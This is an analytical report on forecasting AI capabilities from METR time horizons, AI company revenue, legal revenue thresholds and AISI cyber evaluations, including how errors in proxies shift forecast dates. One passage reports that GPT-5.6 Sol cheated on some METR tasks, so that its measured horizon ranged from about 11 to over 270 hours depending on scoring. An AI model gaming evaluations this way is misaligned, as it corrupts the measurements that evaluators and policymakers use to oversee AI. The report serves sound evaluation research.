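METR's tasks are tidier than most work. In its original study, METR rated them on 16 kinds of messiness, or ways that real work tends to differ from a test, and found that agents did worse on the messier tasks. It later found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the result as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

The drop can be large in coding. METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) attributes the rejections to poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. Maintainers also reject some human contributions, so part of this gap would exist for any author.

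Even a smaller rejection rate would shorten a horizon drastically. Suppose reviewers reject three eighths of the work that passes the tests, however long the task is. A model must then pass the tests 80% of the time to get half of its work accepted, because five eighths of 80% is 50%. Its 50% horizon by human standards would equal its 80% horizon on the tests. For Opus 4.6, that horizon would be about 70 minutes instead of 12 hours. If reviewers rejected half of the passing work at every length, the model could never get more than half of its work accepted, even on the shortest tasks. In practice, reviewers probably reject less of the work on short, simple tasks.

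Rejected code may still be useful, since a maintainer can often fix it faster than they could write it from scratch. Human review also matters less for some dangerous capabilities, because a program that breaks into a computer has done what the attacker wanted even if the code is badly written.

### Do long horizons save people time?

METR has also directly measured AI's effect on programmers' speed. In a 2025 randomized trial, models from early that year slowed experienced developers by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The best models then had time horizons of about an hour.

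The two results are compatible. Suppose a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take a developer one hour. The developer spends 40 minutes on each one giving instructions, waiting and checking the result, and then does the failed half by hand. The average is 70 minutes per task, which is 17% slower than working alone. METR's one-hour tasks take an hour for someone new to the code. A developer who knows it may need only 20 minutes, so using the AI could slow them down even more.

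The 19% figure was measured with tools from early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to models with horizons many times as long. By late 2025, METR was running a longer replication and extension of the trial, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). It issued an update on February 24, 2026, a week after publishing another way to estimate the time saved, using transcripts of coding agents' work. Both appear in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

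OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, examines how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. Agents finished 46% of the tasks researchers delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That implies a 50% horizon of roughly two to three hours on real research work, compared with about a work week on METR's longer tasks for models of the same period.

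Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the same models at 80% success and puts the gap at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Other figures in the essay imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI horizon fits well with the 46%, because a 12-minute 80% horizon corresponds to a two-hour 50% horizon if the slope is 0.6.

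Naam's multiples are less certain than they look because they compare the companies' data with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than with horizons METR measured. Researchers may also delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible, whereas METR mostly uses tasks that a person has completed. Even without the extrapolation, though, there is a more than tenfold gap between two to three hours and a work week. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If this continues, the benchmark overstates the rate of progress on real work as well as its level, and the error in the rate would be more serious for a forecaster.

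### Long horizons and wide use outside software

Software and closely related fields have both long time horizons and heavy use of AI. Information security analysts and computer and information research scientists were among the heaviest users in the survey by Bick and colleagues, and METR's tasks come largely from those two fields and software engineering.

In other occupations, AI use doesn't seem to match time horizons. Chief executives use AI almost as much, though nobody has shown that models can do long stretches of an executive's work, and METR's November results on judgment suggest that they can't. An executive can still get a lot of use from a model that drafts one memo at a time. Medical secretaries do many short tasks that should be well within the horizon of current models, yet few of them use AI. Mathematics may be another field with long horizons, but there are so few mathematicians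 that a survey of 20,000 workers would include hardly any.

Software probably has both long time horizons and wide use of AI because its results are easy to check. AI developers can use automatic tests as a reward in training, which lengthens horizons. Programmers are more willing to use AI when tests quickly show whether the code works. The same tests let METR score thousands of runs. Researchers have trouble measuring horizons where results are hard to check, which is part of the reason long horizons are lacking outside software.

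## Revenue as a measure of AI progress

Revenue can reflect how useful AI is even in fields where researchers have no good test, because customers judge the results and keep paying or stop. For this reason, some forecasters extrapolate AI companies' revenue instead of benchmark scores or time horizons.

### Why some forecasters prefer revenue

A developer can train a model to do well on a benchmark, but it is much harder to persuade thousands of companies to keep paying for a model that doesn't help them. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Stefan Schubert (2026) argues that hype is a more convincing explanation for valuations and investments than for spending by people who use AI every day. He considers revenue growth arguably the most direct evidence that AI will make up a large share of the economy within a decade.

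Revenue also combines every paid use, from legal research to customer service, in a single unit. It has a natural end point, because AI companies can't earn much more than the world economy produces, which is roughly $100 trillion a year. By contrast, no benchmark score corresponds to AI doing most of the world's work.

Revenue can still mislead, because companies have some freedom in how they calculate it.

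### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Booked revenue is what a company earned over a past period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year, so it is usually higher than booked revenue for a growing company. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its figures come from its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and later amendments. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come mostly from people who spoke to reporters.

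| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Booked, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $6.7 billion |
| Booked, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Third quarter times four | $68 billion | $40 billion |
| Latest run rate | $81 billion (October 31) | About $50 billion (end of November) |

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives Anthropic's quarterly figures. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company booked $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of the year. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI gave investors its third-quarter revenue figure.

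Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). One busy month can therefore raise the figure a lot. OpenAI combines active subscriptions with a projection of usage over the year, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

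The choice of period also affects the growth rate. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's run rate rose by 14% in October, which would be nearly fivefold growth if it continued for a year. But October's run rate was only about 20% above the annualized figure for the third quarter, whose midpoint was two months earlier, and that pace is slightly less than threefold growth a year. The run rate and the quarterly figure are calculated under different rules, so neither growth rate is precise.

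The companies also count sales differently. Anthropic includes all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share in some channels, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. If the cloud companies kept a fifth of those sales, counting only Anthropic's share would reduce its $17 billion to about $15.3 billion. This difference would matter little for a trend over several years, but it makes comparisons between the companies unreliable.

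### Larsen's path from $10 billion to $10 trillion

In early 2026 the forecaster Thomas Larsen used Anthropic's revenue to argue for short timelines. That revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and reached $10 billion at the end of 2025. Larsen guessed that the leading AI company would have between $100 billion and $10 trillion in annual revenue when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. He defined AGI as AI so useful that removing it would slow AI research more than removing the human researchers would.

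If revenue starts at $10 billion and grows by a factor of g each year, the number of years it takes to reach R billion is:

t = ln(R/10) / ln(g)

| Growth per year | Reaches $100 billion | Reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Eightfold | Early 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| Threefold | Early 2028 | Spring 2032 |

The eightfold row is closer to the growth in press reports. According to reported figures that Epoch AI collected for both companies, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $100 million in October 2023 and grew by an average of slightly under eightfold a year through the end of 2025. Larsen expected growth to slow, and at threefold growth his range of dates widens from two years to more than four.

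So far, Anthropic is ahead of the tenfold path. Its run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, compared with $68 billion on that path. To reach a run rate of $100 billion by the end of the year, it needs to grow by about 11% a month in November and December, less than it grew in October. That is within reach, although Anthropic warns in its filing that growth will slow, perhaps sharply. Its booked revenue for 2026 will almost certainly fall far short of $100 billion, since it would have to book $67 billion in the fourth quarter, about four times as much as in the third.

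Most of the lead comes from the first half of the year. Tenfold annual growth requires revenue to rise 78% each quarter. Anthropic's booked revenue rose 144% in the second quarter but only 47% in the third. At the third-quarter pace, its run rate would reach $10 trillion around the end of 2029. If it tripled each year from October's level, it would get there in early 2031.

Reaching the first mark, $100 billion a year, would be weak evidence of AGI, since an ordinary business can earn far more than that. Walmart's annual revenue is about $700 billion. Larsen chose $100 billion as the lower limit mainly because AGI in 2026 seemed unlikely to him. The upper limit is better justified. A company earning a tenth of the world's output would probably be selling AI to nearly every industry, and a company whose model had a serious weakness would have trouble doing that within two or three years.

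The upper limit also makes the argument partly circular. If a company could earn $10 trillion by 2028 only with AGI, anyone who expects that revenue by 2028 is already assuming AGI by 2028. Past revenue growth is still reasonable evidence of how quickly AI has become more useful, but a forecast also needs a reason for the growth to continue. Yarrow Bouchard makes this objection in a comment on Schubert's essay, pointing out that nobody extrapolates a car's acceleration until it passes the speed of light. Bouchard adds that narrow AI products could earn a lot of money without leading to AGI.

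### Erdil's long timeline and Greenblatt's reply

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) used revenue to argue that AI would take much longer to automate all remote work than many of his colleagues expected. He started from Dingel and Neiman's finding that jobs that can be done remotely pay 46% of US wages. Labor receives about 60% of US output, so those jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

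Erdil then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. Nvidia publishes quarterly accounts, and it sells to buyers across the whole industry. If its revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. Erdil didn't expect that, because very fast growth usually slows. For example, internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, adjusted for inflation. He thought it more plausible that AI's growth rate would fall by about 30% with each doubling of revenue.

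A simplified calculation shows how much this assumption matters. Going from about $100 billion to $20 trillion takes between seven and eight doublings. Suppose there are seven and the first takes one year:

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 15% | 12 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% (linear growth) | 127 years |

Erdil's median estimate was about 20 years. He also based it on a separate calculation of when the world's AI chips would have more computing power than all human brains combined. He put the probability of full automation of remote work within ten years at about 30%.

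Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied with a calculation that pointed to 2029. He estimated that AI companies' revenue for 2025 was $20 billion, half of it in the US, and that it was tripling each year. He also assumed that AI adds ten times as much to output as AI companies earn, because their customers keep most of the benefit. AI would account for 20% of US output, or about $6 trillion, once US revenue reached $600 billion. That is 60 times the US figure for 2025 and would take 3.7 years to reach at that growth rate. If the trend held, he expected remote work to be fully automated at around the same time.

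The two calculations differ in several ways, and changing one assumption at a time shows which differences matter most:

| Starting revenue | End point | Growth per year | Time without a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, about $100 billion | $20 trillion | Twofold | 7.6 years |
| AI companies, $20 billion | $20 trillion | Threefold | 6.3 years |
| AI companies in the US, $10 billion | $600 billion | Threefold | 3.7 years |

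Using AI companies' revenue instead of Nvidia's shortens the forecast by little more than a year. Using the lower end point shortens it by another two and a half. The slowdown makes by far the largest difference, since it can add decades, and past revenue isn't enough to predict it. Greenblatt agreed that growth would probably slow, but he thought it less likely to follow the usual pattern because AI products keep improving, whereas most companies grow by selling a fairly fixed product to more people. He put the chance of reaching $600 billion before 2030 at about 35%.

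Both end points are uncertain. Erdil assumes that AI companies will earn about as much as the workers they replace. If several companies sell equally good AI, competition could push the price far below a human wage, and AI could then do all remote work without its sellers earning $20 trillion. Greenblatt's multiplier allows for this, but the value of ten is a guess. With a multiplier of three, the necessary revenue would be $2 trillion and the date would be about a year later.

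### What moves revenue besides ability

Price is the most obvious influence on revenue. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose an office pays $1,300 a month for AI that sorts its mail. A year later the same work might cost $100, so revenue from that task would have fallen by 92% even though the AI was no less capable.

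Total revenue has risen anyway because customers use far more AI and switch to stronger models, which cost more, so the average price they pay falls by much less than 13-fold. Price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Without them, its revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, assuming customers had used the same amount. But lower prices can attract enough new use to raise revenue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery, along with new models and agents.

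The supply of computing power limits how much a company can sell. Suppose a company triples its chips, raises the share that serves customers from 40% to 60%, and earns twice as much from each of those chips. Its revenue grows ninefold, but only the doubling in revenue per chip could come from better models, and even that might be due to higher prices.

Revenue closely followed the supply of chips in the first years after ChatGPT's release. Erdil estimated in April 2025 that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100, then a standard high-end chip, or its equivalent. This figure had not risen since ChatGPT's release, although models had become much more capable, so a forecaster looking only at revenue per chip would have seen no progress. Total revenue may still have reflected ability, because better models may have led companies to buy more chips.

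Competition shifts revenue between companies. OpenAI's run rate was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and about 20% below the company's target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). The article attributes this partly to customers' poor opinion of GPT-6.2 and describes gains by Google. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October. Someone who followed only OpenAI might have concluded that AI progress had stalled.

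Customers can also reject a capable model for reasons mostly unrelated to its abilities. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to concerns about how long the company keeps data from users of its Fable model. He also mentions a strong rival model from OpenAI, dislike of several Claude Opus releases, and a possible seasonal dip in use.

Much AI use doesn't appear in these figures. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and Meta lets anyone download its Llama models. Epoch AI also left out AI that companies use in their own products, such as the summaries in Google's search results, and sales of other developers' models. Leaving out those resales excluded a lot of revenue. Microsoft's AI business, which includes reselling OpenAI's models, reportedly had annualized revenue of $13 billion in January 2025. OpenAI's own annualized revenue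 was $4 billion in September 2024.

Sales effort also affects revenue. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to Ehsan. This roughly 12-fold increase is almost the same as the increase in quarterly revenue, so most of the revenue growth may have come from more organizations becoming heavy users. The evidence isn't conclusive, because existing customers can also cross the $100,000 line by spending more. Meanwhile, OpenAI is expanding its advertising business, and advertisers pay for people's attention as much as for what the model can do.

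Some revenue also comes from uses the seller forbids. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found were violating its usage policies. The percentage does not measure how dangerous those uses were.

### How revenue forecasts have turned out

Greenblatt's forecast of threefold growth implies about $60 billion of AI revenue in 2026. Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months and OpenAI's from the second and third quarters already total $50 billion. If both companies earn as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, the total will be $77 billion, without counting OpenAI's first quarter or any other company's revenue. Revenue is therefore at least three months ahead of his trend.

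The slowdown that Erdil expected has not yet appeared in the combined revenue of these two companies, which was about five times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but it doesn't refute his forecast, which covers decades and uses Nvidia's sales.

Shorter forecasts have had mixed results. OpenAI's internal target for the end of November must have been a little over $60 billion, so the company overestimated its run rate despite having its own sales data. In May, JoshYou, a commenter on Schubert's essay, noted that Anthropic's revenue had tripled in one quarter and correctly predicted that this pace would slow within about three months.

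Benchmark trends from the time of Greenblatt's forecast were further off. Extending METR's original seven-month doubling time from Claude Sonnet 3.7's one-hour horizon gives eight hours by November 2026, but on METR's new tasks the best models have a horizon of about 40 hours for work that doesn't depend on judgment. At the old rate, models would have needed about 16 more months to reach 40 hours. Some of the difference could come from the change of tasks, but the revenue trend still held up better.

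That is only one comparison, and it tests whether revenue predicts future revenue, not whether it predicts what AI can do. Because revenue measures diffusion, it will tend to agree with adoption data whether or not the models have improved. The agreement isn't perfect, since revenue also depends on how much each customer uses. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, while the share of US workers using generative AI rose by only four percentage points in the six months to May.

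A stronger test would be whether revenue growth predicts scores on tasks that few people pay for. Many dangerous capabilities involve such tasks, and developers may restrict the models that have them, which would keep sales low.

### Revenue thresholds in law

Some laws base AI developers' safety obligations partly on revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation.

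California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same amount, counting the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. The developer must also have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance. It is also a rough proxy for who can build a dangerous model, because training the strongest models is expensive. But a company can fund training with investors' money long before it earns enough from customers. Figures that Epoch AI collected imply that Anthropic earned roughly $400 million in 2024. If California's law had applied in 2025, Anthropic would have been below its revenue threshold for the whole year, during which it released Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.5.

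Developers that give their models away may stay below the revenue threshold for longer. Epoch AI thought it unlikely that the Chinese company DeepSeek had earned more than $100 million before January 2025, when it released R1, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta also earned little from its Llama models, but its advertising business puts it far above the threshold. Two developers could therefore release equally capable open-weight models and have different legal duties because one also has a large advertising business.

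People who download a model with public weights can modify it and remove its safeguards, however little they earn. California's computing threshold doesn't subject them to the law's strictest duties, because a developer must also exceed the revenue threshold before those duties apply.

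## How an error in a proxy moves a forecast date

The formula that projected Anthropic's revenue to $10 trillion works for any proxy that grows at a constant percentage rate. It is easier to use with a doubling time:

t = D × log₂(T/P)

If a proxy doubles at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches a threshold is t = D log₂(T/P), where D is the doubling time, T is the threshold and P is the proxy's present level. The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present level and the threshold. Going from a 5-hour time horizon to a 40-hour one is an eightfold rise, or three doublings, which takes 21 months if each doubling takes seven.

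The formula assumes that every doubling takes as long as the last. This assumption matters little over a few doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 10% more or 10% less time than the one before, three doublings take between 12 and 14 months, but ten take between 28 and 69. There is some reason to expect such changes, because Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of task length are not equally hard steps for AI.

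### When the present level is wrong

If the true level is k times lower than the measured one, T/P is k times larger and the wait grows by D × log₂(k). The wait shrinks by the same amount if the true level is k times higher. The threshold cancels out, so the shift is the same whether the threshold is one year away or ten.

| Level wrong by a factor of | Shift at a 7-month doubling | At 4.3 months | At 3.6 months |
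|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.1 months | 2.5 months | 2.1 months |
| 2.3 | 8.4 months | 5.2 months | 4.3 months |
| 10 | 23 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 33 | 35 months | 22 months | 18 months |

ErnestScribbler estimates that METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 if its figures for how long tasks take humans had a large systematic error. Naam puts the gap between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's experience with its own research at a factor of 33. The faster horizons grow, the fewer months either error moves the forecast date, because growth closes the same gap sooner.

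Some level errors cancel out. If all of METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are 2.3 times too long, and a forecaster sets the threshold by pointing to one of METR's own tasks, the threshold and the proxy are both inflated by the same factor and the forecast date doesn't move. The error matters when the threshold comes from somewhere else, such as a judgment that an AI able to do a week of real work would be dangerous.

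In March 2026, METR corrected a small statistical error of this kind. The error had raised Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to about 14.5, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) attributes it to a penalty term that kept the curve fitting from finding the best fit. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the correction delays any date forecast from that model's horizon by about five weeks.

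A much larger uncertainty came up in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the model cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The forecast date for reaching a 40-hour horizon was therefore either almost eight months away or already past, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

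### When the rate is wrong

An error in the assumed doubling time changes the forecast wait by the same proportion. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the forecaster assumed seven, three doublings take 11 months instead of 21, and ten take 36 instead of 70. The same error therefore moves the forecast date further when the threshold is more distant.

Small errors in the rate have little effect on short-range forecasts. A 10% error is larger than ErnestScribbler found in any variation of the analysis, and it would take 12 doublings (a 4,096-fold rise) for it to shift the date as much as a 2.3-fold error in the level.

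Choosing which models to include is a far bigger problem. In January 2026, METR's data gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for models since 2019. At the slower rate, reaching any given level takes 2.2 times as long. More elaborate forecasts are also sensitive to the rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought its dates for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027 after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

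### Lags and missing tasks

If a proxy trails an ability by L months, the ability crosses its threshold L months before the proxy shows it. If the ability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in that time. With a 12-month lag and a four-month doubling time, the ability grows by a factor of 2³, or eight, before the proxy shows the crossing. Proxies based on adoption or annual accounts could easily lag by that much.

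Even direct tests lag. METR added no new model to its public chart between May 8 and early October 2026, and horizons would have more than doubled in that time at the rate METR had estimated. Tests of public models also miss models that companies have not released. For February and March 2026, METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of about 12 hours and judged that internal ones probably had horizons of 16 hours or more. At 4.3 months per doubling, that is a lead of about eight weeks or more.

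A coverage error can distort a forecast more than any of these, because it can change the forecast from a date to "never". METR's November update included a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees judged none of the results useful. A forecaster who put that zero success rate into the formula would divide by zero and get an infinite wait, even though the next model might produce the first useful design.

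The opposite mistake is to forecast the automation of research only from tasks with checkable answers. The formula then gives a definite date, but research won't be automated by then if models never learn to judge which research is worth doing. Proxies with a ceiling fail differently, because a rating that was already at its maximum in 2023 can't rise toward a threshold, however much AI improves.

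### METR's trend as a forecast

METR's record shows how much the growth rate matters. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about 4.9 hours on METR's corrected figures. A 40-hour task, about a week of work, is 8.2 times as long, so the horizon would have to double 3.03 times to reach it.

| Doubling time | Basis | When METR published it | Forecast date for 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
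| 7 months | Models since 2019 | March 2025 | August 2027 |
| 4.3 months | Models since 2023 | January 2026 | December 2026 |
| 3.6 months | Longer tasks | November 2026 | October 2026 |
| 2.9 months | Models since 2024 | January 2026 | August 2026 |

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results that put recent models' time horizon at about a work week on checkable tasks. The seven-month trend had therefore predicted this level at least nine months too late, while the 4.3-month rate came close. The 3.6-month rate also fits well, but METR fitted it to results that already included the new models, so it doesn't count as a forecast.

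The 4.3-month rate did well partly by luck. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, which alone spreads the forecast from August 2026 to April 2027. METR also changed its tasks between the two measurements, so the 4.9 hours and the 40 hours may not be on quite the same scale.

It was also not obvious beforehand which rate to use. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt calculated in August 2025 that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. But he had also seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by that month, and the new GPT-5 had reached little more than two hours. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much.

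Forecasters can reduce the error a wrong rate causes by restarting the forecast from each new model. Someone who still assumed seven-month doublings could have restarted in February 2026 from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The forecast date for 40 hours would have moved from August 2027 to February 2027, removing about two thirds of the error.

In its March 2025 paper, METR forecast when AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. Its central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval of about two years. Using the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 moved that estimate to 2027 or even late 2026, but METR had little confidence in a trend based on seven models.

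That faster trend now looks like the better guide. Going from 40 hours in November 2026 to 167 hours takes just over two doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach 167 hours in July 2027, and at 4.3 months, in August. Even if growth fell back to the original seven-month rate, they would reach it in early 2028, before the paper's main interval begins. These dates are still extrapolations, and they apply only to tasks like METR's.

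METR's staff also expected slower progress. In an informal poll in late 2025, about a dozen employees gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. They saw a substantial chance that METR would have no comparable figure to report, because it had so few long tasks.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the year would end with a horizon of 24 hours, and gave 40 hours as her 80th percentile. The old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent speedup was real. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours.

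If the 40-hour figure is right, the January forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 and the March forecast was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. At 3.6 months per doubling, the first error corresponds to less than three months and the second to almost five. It is too early to call the March forecast wrong, though, because METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, and the strongest model's horizon may be well above a work week.

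### Nobody has measured the threshold

Researchers can use data to argue about P and D, but they have almost none for T. Nobody has measured what task length, revenue or exposure score corresponds to a given amount of harm.

METR chose a one-month horizon as its threshold for two reasons. First, the researcher Richard Ngo had argued in an earlier essay that an AI that outperformed most experts given a month for a task would also have to be better than people at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees begin to be useful after roughly a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the context of a job. METR wrote that it could not rule out catastrophic harm from such a system. These are sensible reasons to watch for month-long tasks, but none of them is a measurement of danger.

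An error in the threshold has the same effect on the date as an error in the level. A tenfold error moves the date by 23 months if horizons double every seven months, and by 12 months if they double every 3.6. If the best guess for the threshold is 167 hours but the true value could be ten times lower or higher, the threshold could be anywhere from 17 to 1,670 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a measured horizon of about 17 hours in April 2026. Models would reach 1,670 hours in mid-2028 if horizons doubled every 3.6 months. The danger could have begun eight months ago or be a year and a half away, even if the measured horizons and the trend are exactly right.

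A threshold in hours also needs a success rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that, on METR's original trend, AI would reach 80% success on a task 14 months after reaching 50%. The gap is wider for Opus 4.6, whose time horizon is 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. Closing it would again take about 14 months, even at the faster doubling time of 4.3 months. An attacker who can try many times may need a success rate far below 50%, which would make the forecast date earlier.

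Developers can avoid translating hours into harm by defining a threshold in other terms. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress in AI capabilities, but this speedup is also hard to measure. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted METR's investigation of Anthropic as showing that the company had already met it. METR's central estimate was a doubling, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so the evidence is consistent with both views.

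### The costs of warning too early or too late

With this much uncertainty, the date on which safeguards should be ready depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose each month of being late costs a and each month of being early costs b. Let q be the probability that the dangerous capability arrives before the safeguards. Delaying the safeguards by one more month adds a cost of a with probability q and saves b with probability 1 − q. The best date is where the two balance:

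a × q = b × (1 − q), so q = b/(a + b)

Shops use the same rule to decide how much stock to order. If being early and being late are equally bad, q is 50% and the safeguards should be ready by the median date. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, q is 10% and they should be ready by the 10th-percentile date.

In the example above, the median date for a 167-hour threshold is July 2027. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the true threshold is within a factor of ten of that. The date with only a 10% chance of being too late is then July 2026, 12 months before the median, and it has already passed. Two people who agree on every measurement can therefore set deadlines a year apart if one accepts a higher risk of being too late.

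The argument for accepting early warnings is that the harm from a late one can be irreversible. A company can lift an unnecessary restriction, but it can't recall a stolen model or undo an attack. Safeguards also take time to build, so a warning needs to come before the capability does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks little time is left, since AI that speeds up its own development could shorten the remaining doubling times. Forecasts based on the long-run rate of METR's trend gave dates that were too late, which lends this argument some support.

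The argument against acting early is that early restrictions also harm people. Safeguards against hacking hinder people who defend computer systems, and limits on biological questions can delay medical research. People are also more likely to ignore a warning if earlier ones seemed wrong. Under the nine-to-one rule, safeguards should be ready earlier than needed nine times out of ten, and critics will see each of those cases as a false alarm.

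Naam argues for longer timelines. If OpenAI's models can reliably do only about 12 minutes of real research work, a 40-hour task is 7.6 doublings away. That is more than two years at 3.6 months per doubling and four and a half years at seven months. Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee also supports longer timelines. This evidence is a good reason to doubt early dates for dangers that depend on long, messy projects. It applies less to hacking, where success is easy to check and an attacker doesn't need tidy work.

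Part of the disagreement goes away if developers decide separately when to prepare a safeguard and when to switch it on. Building and testing it early costs the developer money but takes nothing away from users, so an early date is easy to justify. Most of the drawbacks that critics worry about come from switching it on, and developers can wait for stronger evidence before doing that.

That evidence would have to come from tests hard enough to detect the danger. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Relying partly on information from Anthropic, it judged that the model was roughly on trend and probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. A developer who had planned to act when a model passed a test harder than those 38 tasks would have had no such test to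 run.

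## Cyberattack capability: the proxies against events

AI's hacking ability grew so quickly in 2026 that forecasters can already check predictions from late 2025 against results. The most useful record comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before release. AISI measures time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software. Its first estimate of the growth rate held for about three months, and its second held for about two.

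### How AISI measures hacking ability

In each task in AISI's main test suite, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained practice system. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the suite had 96 tasks by July 2026. The easiest tasks are suited to a technical person who knows little about security, and the hardest usually require ten or more years of experience.

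AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how the institute turns results into horizons. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for those six. Each model may use at most 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) per task. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its example.

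AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it. The institute had only two ranges in the spring of 2026, too few to calculate a horizon from.

### What the wrong growth rate would have cost

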